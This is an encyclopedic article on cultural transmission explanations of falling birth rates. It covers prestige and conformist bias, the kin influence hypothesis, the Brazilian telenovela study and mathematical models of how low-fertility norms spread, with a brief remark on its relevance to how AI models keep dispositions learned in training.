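# Cultural transmission accounts of the demographic transition

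## The fall in birth rates and what a cultural explanation of it claims

The demographic transition is the change in a population from high mortality and fertility to low mortality and fertility. Deaths usually fall first and births follow some decades later, so the population grows fast in between. The change began in Europe. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), every country has now at least entered the phase of falling births.

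Better food, sanitation and medicine explain much of the fall in deaths. The fall in births is harder to explain, because people were richer and healthier than their ancestors but had fewer children. Cultural transmission is the passing on of beliefs, preferences and practices by teaching, imitation and other social learning. Cultural transmission accounts say that people learned from one another to prefer small families, or ways of life that leave little room for children, much as they learn a religion. Other researchers emphasize evolved drives or the cost of raising a child.

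### Three declines and the world figures

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if her childbearing followed the age-specific birth rates of a given year. Because the rate reflects a single year's births, it falls for some years when many women put off having children, even if they later have as many as their mothers had. The replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a generation replaces itself, about 2.1 where mortality is low. Two children replace the parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. The replacement level is higher where more children die.

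France went first. French couples began to limit births in the second half of the eighteenth century, roughly a hundred years before most of Europe, which one line of research ties to an early loss of religious authority. French women had around five children each in the middle of that century, about three and a half by 1850 and fewer than three by 1900. England industrialized earlier than France, yet English women still had close to five children each in the early 1870s. The rate then dropped to about two by the early 1930s. (The older figures are rounded estimates, which historians have rebuilt from parish registers and censuses.)

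South Korea's fertility rate fell much faster. It dropped from about six in 1960 to replacement level in the early 1980s, a decline that took France well over a century. It then fell further, to 1.24 in 2015 and 0.72 in 2023, according to Capital Business' *S. Korea's total fertility rate hits 4-year high in 2025* (2026). The rate has since recovered somewhat, to 0.8 in 2025 according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and to 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026 according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range*. A ministry official quoted in the JoongAng article credited more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. Marriages have begun to fall again, and 0.90 is less than half the replacement level.

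The United Nations estimates the world fertility rate at 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. Fertility is below 2.1 in 131 of the 237 countries and areas it tracks, and 68 per cent of the world's people live in those 131. The United Nations expects the world rate to reach 2.1 in 2050, but that date may be too late. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who adjusted the 2026 estimate for recent birth registrations and arrived at no more than 2.19. They also put the world's replacement level at about 2.20, since mortality and the balance of the sexes vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap between the two figures is well within measurement error.

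The same paper's national fertility rates for 2025 are more informative about causes. Mexico's rate was 1.51 and Iran's was 1.35, while Colombia was at 1.01 and Thailand at only 0.87. None of these countries is among the world's richest, so a country does not have to become wealthy before its fertility falls far below replacement.

### The evolutionary puzzle and three kinds of answer

In most species, an animal with more food, more territory or higher rank leaves more offspring. Natural selection favours whatever raises genetic fitness, or success in passing on genes, and extra resources normally raise it. For most of human history, richer and higher-ranking people also typically had more children. Then fertility began to decline across the world as wealth increased, a puzzle described by the evolutionary demographer Rebecca Sear (2015) in *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human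 Fertility*. Daniel Vining in 1986 called this the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", and the anthropologist Heidi Colleran (2024), in *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*, describes how it has since become a focus for much of her field.

One plausible but incomplete explanation is that evolved drives no longer lead to large families because the environment has changed. People did not need to evolve a wish for a particular number of children. Desires for sex and status were enough, because sex led to babies and status helped more of them survive. Contraception now lets people have sex without having babies, and a large family gets in the way of the schooling and careers through which people gain status. Two hundred years is too short for genes to adapt to these changes. But this mismatch does little to explain why fertility fell in France a century before it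 fell in England. Modern contraceptives also cannot have started declines that were well under way before the pill existed. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, points out that withdrawal has been critical in many declines, and that theorists have done almost no work on fertility decline from this perspective.

In a second family of answers, parents have fewer children and invest more in each. These answers come mostly from human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour responds to the costs and benefits of people's surroundings, and they are close to the standard economic account. In a labour market that rewards skills, each additional year of schooling can improve a child's prospects, and there is no obvious point at which a parent has spent enough. A couple with a fixed budget must then choose between many children with little schooling and a few with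 a lot. Colleran notes that in early models of this kind, raising the cost of marriage and child-rearing could be enough to make the best number of children very low.

This is enough for an economic argument, but an evolutionary one also requires that the better-equipped children at some point leave more descendants than they would have as members of a larger family. Colleran found no evidence that they do, and reports that modellers have struggled to create conditions in which low-fertility lineages outlast high-fertility ones. Some defenders reply that the strategy led to more descendants in the past but no longer does. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the same reasoning as the misfiring-drives explanation.

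In the remaining family of explanations, people learn low fertility from one another. Its proponents, the cultural evolutionists, agree that selection shaped the human capacity for social learning, since copying others is usually easier than finding everything out alone. But once people learn from others on a large scale, a practice can spread because it is easy to notice or because admired people follow it, even if those who adopt it leave fewer descendants. A low-fertility trait is any learned preference or practice that leads to fewer children. It may be a small-family norm, which is a shared expectation that couples should have only a few children, or a preference for long education or a demanding career that leads to fewer children without anyone planning it.

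A behavioural ecologist can accept nearly all of this and still deny that culture is the cause. On that view, the returns to schooling rose, and social learning only spread the information to parents, who responded sensibly. The cultural account adds something only if whom people know and admire changes how many children they have even when the costs and benefits are the same. This is difficult to test because a school, for example, both makes children more expensive and introduces girls to teachers and books with other ideas about how to live. The United Nations treats the changing economics of large families and the spread of new attitudes as concurrent processes in every region.

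### Whom people learn from, and what they pick up

Cultural evolutionists classify the transmission of a trait by who people learn it from. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, as when a daughter grows up expecting to have about as many children as her mother thinks proper. Oblique transmission is learning from other members of the older generation, as when a pupil absorbs a teacher's view that exams come before marriage. Horizontal transmission is learning from peers, as when a young wife hears from friends which contraceptive they use and how many children they plan to have.

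The route matters because parents with a low-fertility norm have fewer children to pass it to. Suppose half the couples in a population hold a two-child norm and have two children, the other half have four, and all children copy their parents. Only a third of the next generation will hold the two-child norm. If a quarter of the children from the larger families learn it from teachers or friends instead, the norm's share stays at half, and if more do, it grows. A teacher can also influence hundreds of pupils, far more than the two children of a low-fertility couple. For this reason Colleran expects oblique and horizontal transmission to spread new traits faster than vertical transmission.

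Learners are also selective, and the literature describes this as a set of biases. With a content bias, a person adopts a trait for its own apparent merits. For example, a couple might consider school fees and the size of their flat, and conclude that two children would suit them better than five. This is very close to the cost–benefit reasoning of the economic account.

Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others respect, including traits that did not earn them the respect. For example, the former pupils of a village schoolteacher who married late and has two children might admire her learning and salary, and some might also copy her late marriage and small family. Sear explains that this tendency could have evolved because people who learn from those with high status may pick up some of the behaviour that leads to it. It is hard to tell whether the pupils are copying the teacher's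 small family by accident or have correctly noticed that a small family is part of how one becomes a teacher. Colleran regards this ambiguity as a real obstacle to separating the cultural account from the economic one.

Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. If seven couples in ten stop at two children, someone who copies a couple at random has a 70 per cent chance of stopping at two, and a conformist has a higher chance. The same bias works against small families while they are rare. If nine couples in ten have six children, a conformist is less likely than a random copier to follow the tenth. So conformity should delay the start of a decline in birth rates and speed it up once enough couples have changed, which would give the S-shaped curve seen in the spread of new technologies.

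When Sear reviewed the field in 2015, it was still unclear how far these biases explain actual declines in birth rates. Theorists had modelled the prestige argument mathematically, but nobody had tested it rigorously against data.

### Origin, spread and maintenance

Researchers disagree about these accounts partly because they treat fertility decline as a single event with a single cause. Colleran proposes splitting it into three phases (the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility) and allows that a different process may drive each. The table simplifies her much longer list of hypotheses.

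| Phase | What needs explaining | Accounts that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Why some people first had fewer children | Misfiring drives; investment in fewer children; inheritance of wealth; competition for prestigious positions; weaker influence of relatives |
| Spread | Why other people followed | Prestige bias; conformist bias; education that changes whom people learn from; competition between groups |
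| Maintenance | Why high-fertility families have not brought high fertility back | A continuing supply of new ways of life that favour small families |

The accounts based on drives and on parental investment both belong to the origin phase. Cultural accounts dominate the other two phases, and critics have often complained that they describe how low fertility spreads without explaining why it arose. Colleran largely accepts this criticism. The cultural models typically assume that high-status people already have fewer children, which an account of origins has to explain.

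Two cultural hypotheses do address how the decline began. The first is about competition for prestige. Almost anyone can become a parent, but only one person can become the head of a given company, and those who win such positions may have given up having children to do so. Their success then makes them highly visible to everyone else. The second hypothesis is that birth rates fell as relatives came to make up a smaller share of people's social circles. It assumes that relatives encourage childbearing a little more than friends and colleagues do. Colleran's table lists this hypothesis under origins, but the text discusses it under spread.

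The division also makes some conflicting evidence easier to interpret. Field studies in populations at an early stage of the transition have mostly struggled to find social transmission, while Colleran cites work on later stages that found strong effects consistent with it. Both results could be right if low fertility begins as a response to costs and then spreads by copying. Maintenance is a separate problem. Children tend to resemble their parents in family size, so the descendants of large families should in time outnumber everyone else unless something keeps leading them to have smaller families.

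AI researchers are interested in this history because humans are a known case of learners whose values were shaped first by natural selection and then by what they learned from other people. An AI model may likewise acquire one set of dispositions in training and then go on learning by a different criterion, so the human case is relevant to how much of the first set would survive.

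## Learning about family size from prestigious people rather than relatives

The best-known cultural explanation of falling birth rates comes from Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist, and Robert Boyd, an anthropologist. They published a first mathematical treatment in 1984. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, then discussed the demographic transition at the end of a chapter on conflicts between cultural and genetic evolution, and Richerson and Boyd (2004), in *Not by Genes Alone*, returned to it two decades later. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the later version at length in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. The argument has four steps:

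1. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other educated professionals. These posts bring high pay and status, so many people compete for them.
2. People who put off marriage and children to study and advance at work have an advantage in that competition.
3. High-status people have more influence than others on what everyone else learns.
4. The beliefs and values that win professional posts therefore spread. Because they usually lead people to have fewer children, family size falls.

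According to this argument, people can end up with small families without wanting them. A girl who admires her doctor may copy the doctor's ambition and long years of study, and find at 35 that she has time for only one or two children. Whether she becomes a doctor herself makes little difference, because most people who compete for scarce posts don't get them but still put off having children while they try.

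People clearly compete for professional posts. Delaying marriage and children plausibly helps them compete, but this is harder to establish because people who never wanted many children may be the ones who choose demanding careers. The advantage also applies more to women than to men, because a man whose wife raised the children could have both a career and a large family. When English birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century, the professions were almost entirely closed to women, so delay must have worked mainly through men who waited to marry until they could afford a household. People today seem to connect status with delay. In two experiments described in PsyPost's *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later* (2023), people who had just read about social status preferred to marry and have their first child later than the comparison group.

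Richerson and Boyd cite an experiment on opinions about student activism as evidence that high-status people influence others. Some subjects first heard the opinion of an expert on activism, some heard that of an expert on the Ming dynasty, and some heard no one's. According to Overcoming Bias, subjects were as likely to adopt the Ming expert's opinion as the activism expert's. Knowing about the Ming dynasty gives no insight into student protest, so this is a clear case of prestige bias. But stating an opinion in a laboratory has little consequence, and people may copy more carefully when deciding whether to have another child.

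### Cultural parents and runaway prestige

A cultural parent is anyone a person learns a belief or practice from. A person has two biological parents but can have dozens of cultural parents, including teachers, managers, priests and celebrities. A teacher with one child of her own is a cultural parent to everyone she teaches, so her outlook can spread even though her family is small.

Richerson and Boyd attribute the demographic transition at least partly to the growth of learning outside the family. Their 1984 work showed that a belief learned from non-parents can spread because it helps people into influential positions, even if those people have fewer children. They count the Amish and Hutterites as support for their argument, because both groups have customs that limit such outside influence and have kept large families despite considerable wealth.

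Prestige bias can also reinforce itself. Boyd and Richerson compare this to the evolution of the peacock's tail. If peahens prefer long tails, long-tailed males father more chicks, and those chicks inherit both the longer tail and the preference for it. Tail length and the preference can then increase together, far beyond any practical use. Similarly, pupils who admire a well-educated teacher acquire both more schooling and the view that schooling makes a person admirable. When these pupils grow up, they admire people with even more schooling than their teacher had. The years of study can keep rising until the drawbacks become prohibitive, and the age at which people start a family rises with them.

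The same runaway process would increase family size in a society that admires men with many wives and many sons. Runaway prestige can explain why a decline in family size went so far once admired people had small families, but not why they had small families to begin with.

### Why people would evolve a bias that can mislead them

Learning everything for oneself is slow and sometimes dangerous. A person who tests every berry will eventually eat a poisonous one, but would probably survive by copying their elders. Copying only saves effort, however, if learners take most of what they see on trust. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that this credulity leads learners to adopt harmful beliefs too.

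In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explain why people would copy admired individuals. They distinguish prestige, which is freely given deference, from dominance, which rests on threats. A skilled hunter has little reason to let novices follow him around unless he gets something in return, so they offer him praise, favours and attention. Because everyone can see this deference, a newcomer who cannot yet judge hunting skill can choose whom to copy by watching whom the others listen to.

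The newcomer still cannot tell which of the hunter's habits make him successful. It could be the shape of his arrows, how early he gets up or the prayer he says before he leaves. Copying all of them makes sense as long as the useful habits help more than the useless ones harm. It would also have posed little risk to reproduction in most past societies, where high-ranking people typically had more children than others.

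Many sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, would object that a learning habit that left people with fewer children should have disappeared long ago. Boyd and Richerson call this the argument from natural origins, which is that if culturally acquired behaviour tended to reduce genetic fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tested that premise on an imaginary species called the snerdwump. The snerdwumps' environment has two possible states, and a different behaviour suits each one. Some snerdwumps examine the environment for themselves and always choose the right behaviour, but this takes time or puts them in danger. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which is quicker or safer, but the behaviour they copy may be outdated.

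When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has recently checked the environment, so copiers do better than individual learners. If everyone copied, nobody would check, and the information would eventually become worthless. Selection therefore increases the share of copiers only until they do as well as individual learners. An individual learner's fitness doesn't depend on how many others copy, so the population ends up no fitter, on average, than before anyone copied, even though selection favoured copying at every step.

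Rogers also calculated how closely behaviour would follow the environment. The correlation between them is

r = (1 − c) / ((1 − s)(1 − u))

where c is the share of the benefit that individual learning costs, s is the share that social learning costs, and u is the chance in each generation that the environment is reset at random. Suppose that individual learning uses up half the benefit, copying is free and the environment has a one in ten chance of being reset. Then eight snerdwumps in nine will be copiers and r will be 0.56. A quarter of the copiers will be doing the wrong thing for their environment, and selection will not correct this, because checking would cost them as much as they would gain.

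Rogers's model refutes the argument from natural origins as a general rule, which is all that Rogers claims. It gives much less support to the prestige account of fertility, which requires people to err consistently towards having too few children. Snerdwumps copy at random and err only because what they copy is out of date. Rogers also expects that in a more realistic model, selection would shape learning most for behaviours with large effects on fitness. Few behaviours affect fitness more than the number of children a person has, so we would expect people to be unusually careful about whose family size they copy.

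One reply is that people did not evolve a defense against this mistake because admired people used to have large families. That seems reasonable, but it makes the prestige account a version of the misfiring-drives explanation, with the tendency to copy admired people as the drive that misfires.

### Soap operas in Brazil

Some of the best evidence that people learn about family size from admired strangers comes from *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), a study of Brazil's evening soap operas, or telenovelas, by the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea. Brazil's total fertility rate fell from about six in 1960 to under three in 1991, without a government campaign for smaller families. Over the same period one network, Rede Globo, came to dominate television, and a large part of the population watched its telenovelas. The economists coded 115 of these series and found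 that 72 per cent of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the economists could compare births in the same area before and after it arrived, and compare areas that already had the signal with areas that did not. Once her area had the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or about 5 per cent of the average. The economists associated roughly the same difference with another year and a half of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that it came more from viewers stopping childbearing earlier than from their delaying a first child.

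Fertility did not start to drop before Globo's signal arrived, as it might have if the areas that received it early were already modernizing faster. The economists also did not find a similar effect for SBT, a rival network that relied more on imported programmes. That makes it less likely that television in general was responsible, for example by giving couples something else to do in the evening.

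The most persuasive evidence of copying is the names parents gave their children. In about a third of areas with the Globo signal, the 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from a telenovela shown that year, compared with under a tenth of areas without the signal. The cost of raising a child does not depend on the child's name, so the economic account cannot explain this difference. The fall in births was also larger among women close in age to a leading female character, as expected if viewers identified with particular characters.

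But parents who copy a character's name have not necessarily copied her family size. Some viewers may have learned from the programmes that small families could afford nicer homes, which would be closer to a content bias than to prestige bias. The study is good evidence that fictional strangers can change how many children people have, but Brazil's fertility rate fell by more than half in three decades, and television's 5 per cent effect accounts for little of that.

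### The kin influence hypothesis

Telenovela characters, like most teachers and managers, are unrelated to the people who copy them. The psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that this lack of kinship itself affects norms about having children. Because relatives share genes, natural selection should lead them to care about one another's reproduction. A mother may hope that her daughter has a good career, but she would usually also like grandchildren, whereas her daughter's colleagues have no such interest. According to the kin influence hypothesis, conversations between relatives are therefore slightly more favourable to having children than conversations between non-relatives, and norms change as relatives make up a smaller share of people's social networks.

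In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) give the example of the belief that each child needs its own bedroom. A couple who believe this and can afford only three bedrooms will stop at two children. Many such beliefs circulate in any society, but people would be quicker to challenge this one in a group full of would-be grandparents.

The anthropologist Paul Turke argued in 1989 that people have fewer children when they live far from relatives, because raising a family is harder without their help. An economist could accept this explanation without revising the rest of their theory. Newson and colleagues accept that practical help matters, but add that relatives also influence what people think they ought to do.

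They also suggest why selection would let other people's opinions influence such an important decision. Human mothers typically have a child every 2.5 to 3.5 years, compared with every four to five years for chimpanzees and nearly eight for orangutans. They therefore have several dependent children at once and cannot manage without help. A woman who ignored her group's views on when to have a child could have lost that help. Following the group would have been safe while many of its members were relatives who wanted her children to survive.

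To test whether kinship affects reproductive advice, Newson and colleagues recruited 379 women, most of them British, and assigned each at random to one of 16 stories. In every story a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara is either Nicola's mother or her friend. In some stories Nicola is comfortably married, in others her husband is dying, and in others she plans to raise a child without a partner. The participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion of what Nicola should do.

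The results do not clearly support the hypothesis. Whether Barbara was a mother or a friend made no significant difference to the replies, and only a third of the replies contained a clear answer. The relationship did affect the participants' own opinions. When Nicola's husband was dying, the odds of favouring pregnancy were less than a third as high among women who had played her mother as among women who had played her friend. When she was comfortably married, the odds were about twice as high among women who had played her mother, but that difference on its own could easily be due to chance.

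The pattern fits the theory, which predicts that a prospective grandmother will want grandchildren when conditions are right and advise waiting when they are not. But the hypothesis requires relatives to speak more favourably about having children than non-relatives do. The experiment found a difference only in private opinions, and the clearest effect was in the opposite direction. Social norms also mattered much more than kinship. Participants were far less willing to support a woman who planned to raise a child without an acknowledged father than one who was about to be widowed, although both would face similar practical difficulties.

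### Can a weak bias produce a large decline?

Newson and colleagues argue that even a weak bias could have large effects as it accumulates over generations, and they built a simple model to show this. Each young person learns from one parent and one non-parent and ends up with either a high-fertility or a low-fertility norm. The parent's influence has weight A and the non-parent's has weight 1 − A. A parent who holds the low-fertility norm sometimes teaches the high-fertility one anyway, with probability K. A non-parent who holds the high-fertility norm sometimes teaches the low-fertility one, with probability N. If a share p of adults hold the high-fertility norm, its share among the young is

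p′ = p + A·K·(1 − p) − (1 − A)·N·p

Suppose for now that both norms lead to equally many surviving children. The high-fertility norm then settles at a share of A·K / (A·K + (1 − A)·N), which is simply A when the two biases are equally strong. In that case, if A, the weight of parents, falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of the high-fertility norm eventually falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, even if neither bias changes.

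The change is slow if the biases are weak. With both biases at 0.1, the share of people holding the high-fertility norm falls from 90 to 84 per cent after one generation and to 74 per cent after three. By comparison, South Korea's whole fertility decline to replacement level took little more than twenty years. The modelled change would be faster if people revised their views many times over a lifetime. That is realistic, but the model doesn't include it.

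Weak biases also cannot offset a large difference in family size. Newson and colleagues include natural selection in their model, but their formula for the long-run result assumes that selection is weak. In the full model, with the same biases and a parental weight of 0.3, the high-fertility norm's share settles at 54 per cent instead of 30 if people with that norm leave 10 per cent more children. If they leave twice as many, for example four children rather than two, the share settles at 93 per cent, and it would still be 89 per cent if parents had no influence.

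The model has a further difficulty if non-relatives are merely indifferent. When N is zero, the last term of the equation disappears, and the high-fertility norm spreads to everyone however little parents matter. The model therefore produces a decline only if friends and colleagues actively favour small families. Newson and colleagues describe non-relatives mainly as people with no interest in each other's reproduction, which is too weak an assumption to produce that decline.

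The prestige argument could supply what the kin influence hypothesis lacks. If the most influential non-relatives reached their positions by putting off children, they will tend to teach values that lead to small families, whatever they think about children. The number of people who learn from them also doesn't depend on how many children they have, so large families lose much of their advantage in passing on a norm. Newson and colleagues make a similar point, citing Richerson and Boyd's 1984 result that selection on beliefs learned outside the family can weaken or even reverse the advantage of high fertility. The kin influence hypothesis seems much more plausible as an addition to the prestige argument than as a replacement for it.

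### British women and their closest friends

Mathews and Sear (2013), in *Does the kin orientation of a British woman's social network influence her entry into motherhood?*, tested the idea on actual births. They used a British survey that asked people every two years to name their three closest friends outside the household, who could include relatives. The sample was 1,590 childless women aged 16 to 40, followed between 1992 and 2003. For each interview, Mathews and Sear checked whether the woman had a first child between 9 and 27 months later. They started at nine months to exclude women who were already pregnant when they named their friends.

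Women had a first birth after 5 per cent of the interviews in which they named no relatives among their closest friends, 10 per cent of those in which they named one, and about 15 per cent of those in which they named two or three. Much of this difference reflected other factors, mainly household composition. Living with a partner multiplied the risk of a first birth by about six. After adjustment for household, parents' occupations, religion, ethnicity and number of siblings, each additional relative among a woman's closest friends raised the risk by about 21 per cent. Frequent contact with close friends made no difference, so the result does not simply reflect how sociable the women were.

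Mathews and Sear also tried to separate encouragement from practical help, since a relative who lives far away can encourage a woman to have a baby but can't provide daily childcare. Women with a relative who lived within 50 miles and was in touch most days had a 48 per cent higher risk of a first birth than women who named no relatives. The increases were smaller and not statistically significant for relatives who lived nearby but were in touch less often, and for those who lived further away. Mathews and Sear take the importance of frequent contact as a hint that communication matters. But they acknowledge that a relative who lives nearby and is often in touch is also the most likely to babysit, so the result fits Turke's account about as well as Newson's.

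The study could not rule out that women who plan to have children grow closer to their families first, or that some women's personalities draw them to both relatives and motherhood. It also could not fully account for how many living relatives each woman had. Even if the whole effect is causal, it concerns differences between women at one point in Britain's history. It does not show that contact with relatives fell at the right time to explain the original decline in births, and historians still disagree about how far modernization broke up family networks. Newson and colleagues cite cheap mechanized transport as one reason relatives moved apart, but the French decline in births began well before railways existed.

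### Relatives do not always encourage births

A more serious problem is that relatives are sometimes associated with fewer births. Sear (2017) reviews the evidence in *Family and fertility* and finds that in poorer countries the presence of relatives often goes with higher fertility, though not always. In Thailand, women who lived with their husband's family had more children than other women, but women who lived with their own family did not. In richer countries, some studies have linked the presence of relatives to higher fertility, some to lower fertility, and some have found no association. Across eight European countries, women whose mothers had died had their first child later and were more likely to remain childless, which suggests that a living mother encourages births. But women in the same countries who lived with their parents had fewer children.

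Some of these differences probably come from how researchers measure support. Adult children often live with their parents because they have no partner or too little money, and either could delay having children. In a British study, emotional support was associated with a higher chance of having a second child, while money from parents or parents-in-law was associated with a lower chance. Sear suggests that families give money to those who need it most, who may be the couples least able to afford another child.

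Evolutionary theory also predicts some of the negative effects, because relatives should discourage births that come too early or in bad conditions. British teenagers who live with their parents are less likely to become mothers, and the mothers in Newson's role-play discouraged a birth when the husband was dying. This reconciles the theory with the conflicting evidence but makes it harder to test. If relatives can either encourage or discourage births depending on the circumstances, almost any result fits the theory unless researchers specify in advance which circumstances count as good.

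The relevant measure for the demographic transition is relatives' average effect on lifetime fertility. This effect is probably positive in most high-fertility settings, because relatives can delay only one first birth but can encourage several later ones. In low-fertility countries, it could be close to zero. Sear also notes that relatives tend to have small effects on fertility compared with factors such as education. Much of the clearest evidence is about practical help. In Indonesia, having parents or parents-in-law nearby was associated with more births only when they provided help. This is better evidence for Turke's version of the theory than for the claim that relatives spread different norms.

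### Why the first prestigious people had few children

Richerson and Boyd assume that admired people already have fewer children than others, and Newson and colleagues assume that a low-fertility norm already exists and that non-relatives favour it. Neither hypothesis explains how these conditions arose, a gap that Colleran acknowledges in cultural models generally.

Richerson and Boyd's answer is that professional careers require long preparation. This explanation works well for a modern country with universities, competitive exams and many salaried posts, but less well for eighteenth-century France, where few people could hope for such a career. The kin influence hypothesis offers a partial alternative, since people who left home for education or office would have been the first to live mostly among non-relatives. Mathews and Sear cite British studies in which people of higher status had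 less contact with relatives, but the difference was often slight, and the data are from the present day.

Hanson proposes a different origin for the decline in family size in Overcoming Bias. Wealthy parents could spend money on their children's status, and those with fewer children could spend more on each. Children from small families therefore tended to end up with higher status, and people who copied those of high status copied the small families too. Hanson thinks this explanation fits earlier centuries better, while Richerson and Boyd's argument about long careers fits the present. He also thinks the older habit may have made the newer one more likely. He offers no data for this account. Its first step is the familiar economic argument, so if he is right, parental investment began the decline and copying spread it.

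## When a trait that lowers fertility can still spread: the models

People who prefer small families have fewer children to pass that preference to, so it can spread only if they win over enough people from outside their own families. Suppose that people who prefer large families have 40 births a year per 1,000 people, those who prefer small families have 30, and both groups die at the same rate. If the population can grow freely and people who prefer small families are still rare, their share rises when they gain more than 10 net converts a year per 1,000 members. More generally, the preference spreads if its net gain of converts per person exceeds its loss in births per person. The death rate doesn't affect this threshold because it shrinks both groups equally fast.

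Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, put this idea in general terms eight years before they modelled falling birth rates. They define fitness as how effectively a trait propagates, measured by the number of offspring for a gene and the number of people who pick it up for a learned trait. If genes and culture both influence a behaviour, selection on genes favours whatever leaves the most children, while selection on culture favours whatever reaches the most learners. Boyd and Richerson model this as a game between two players, genes and culture. The behaviour settles at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone, and this is usually not the best point for the genes. One possible example is a celibate priesthood, whose members have no children but can teach many unrelated people.

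Genes still control the capacity for culture in this model, so learned traits must benefit genetic fitness on average, although a particular trait can harm it. Boyd and Richerson admit that the model is oversimplified and, following the economist Robert Solow, compare such models to parables. The model shows that genes and culture can conflict, but not how much a trait can reduce fertility before it stops spreading.

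### How lower mortality could help small families spread

Deaths usually fall before births in a demographic transition. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, propose that the first decline helps to cause the second. Their simplest model has xf fast reproducers, with birth rate rf, and xs slow reproducers, with a lower birth rate rs. Both types die at rate d. When fast and slow reproducers meet, some of each change their ways, and β is the rate of switching from fast to slow minus the rate of switching back. The land can hold at most K people, and births become less successful as it fills up. The two populations then change as follows:

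dxf/dt = rf·xf·W − d·xf − β·xf·xs/K

dxs/dt = rs·xs·W − d·xs + β·xf·xs/K

W = 1 − (xf + xs)/K

W is the share of births that succeed despite the crowding. It is close to 1 when the land is nearly empty and falls towards 0 as the population approaches K.

Slow reproducers take over when the death rate d is below rs/(1 + (rf − rs)/β), and fast reproducers take over when d is above rf/(1 + (rf − rs)/β). Both persist at death rates in between.

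Suppose rf is 0.04, rs is 0.03 and β is 0.01. If time is measured in years, rf and rs correspond to the 40 and 30 births per 1,000 people in the earlier example. In a freely growing population, the 10 converts would cancel the 10 missing births, and neither type would gain on the other. With crowding, the two thresholds are 0.015 and 0.02.

| Death rate d | Who remains | Final population | R0 of the slow trait |
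|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Fast reproducers only | 0.375K | 0.6 |
| 0.0175 | Both, in equal numbers | 0.5K | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | Slow reproducers only | 0.67K | 3 |

The last column uses R0, a measure from epidemiology, because the conversion terms have the same form as the infection terms in a model of a virus. R0 is the rate at which the first few slow reproducers gain converts, divided by the rate at which their deaths exceed their successful births. The trait can invade if R0 is above 1.

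The first few slow reproducers do much better when mortality is low. At a death rate of 0.025, fast reproducers fill 37.5 per cent of the available room. For every 1,000 slow reproducers, there are 25 deaths and about 19 successful births a year. They gain fewer than 4 converts, which doesn't make up the shortfall of about 6, so their numbers fall. At a death rate of 0.01, fast reproducers fill 75 per cent of the room. Slow reproducers then have 10 deaths and 7.5 successful births per 1,000, a shortfall of 2.5, but they gain 7.5 converts because they have more people to influence, so their numbers grow. In this example, the slow type spreads whenever more than half the room is filled.

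When mortality is lower, slow reproducers therefore don't have to be as persuasive to spread. At a death rate of 0.025 they can invade only if β is above about 0.017, but at 0.01 they need 0.0033, a fifth as much. They have to be more persuasive if the gap in family size is larger. To take over completely at the lower death rate, they need a β of 0.005 if they have three-quarters as many births as the fast type, and 0.02 if they have half as many.

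All of this depends on the assumption that crowding makes births less successful. If births were equally successful at any population size, the death rate would not affect the comparison, just as it doesn't in the freely growing population. Wodarz and colleagues defend the assumption with evidence that pre-industrial European settlements had local limits on their size.

Crowding is harder to interpret in a demographic transition. It is the assumption that makes mortality matter, but it is also one of the hardest to reconcile with history. In a related simulation, Wodarz and colleagues interpret it as higher infant mortality in denser populations. On that interpretation, infant deaths in the worked example rise from 37.5 to 67 per cent of births as the general death rate falls, whereas infant mortality fell in real transitions. Crowding could instead stand for births that couples avoid or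 postpone, but then the birth rate would fall along with the death rate even if nobody copied anyone, because births must equal deaths once the population stops growing.

### Local copying, growing populations and very low fertility

In a second version of the model, people live on a grid and have children and copy others only within their immediate neighbourhood. When a person chooses whom to copy, slow reproducers always count, while each fast reproducer counts with a probability of 93 per cent. This small difference lets the slow type win at low death rates. When Wodarz and colleagues raise the 93 per cent to 98, or halve the rate of copying, the slow type wins only at even lower death rates. Without copying, the fast type always wins. They find the same pattern when everyone has the same chance of a birth in a given period but some people start having children later, which is closer to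 how careers and education reduce family size.

Real populations grew rapidly while mortality was falling, so a fixed limit on their size is unrealistic. Wodarz and colleagues therefore divide the population into settlements, each with its own limit. Members sometimes leave to found a new settlement, and do so more often as their own fills up. The total population can then keep growing while individual settlements remain crowded. Their simulation reproduces the order of events in a typical demographic transition. When it cuts the death rate to a sixth of its initial level over a generation or two, the population grows faster, and the average birth rate halves about two to three generations after the death rate starts to fall.

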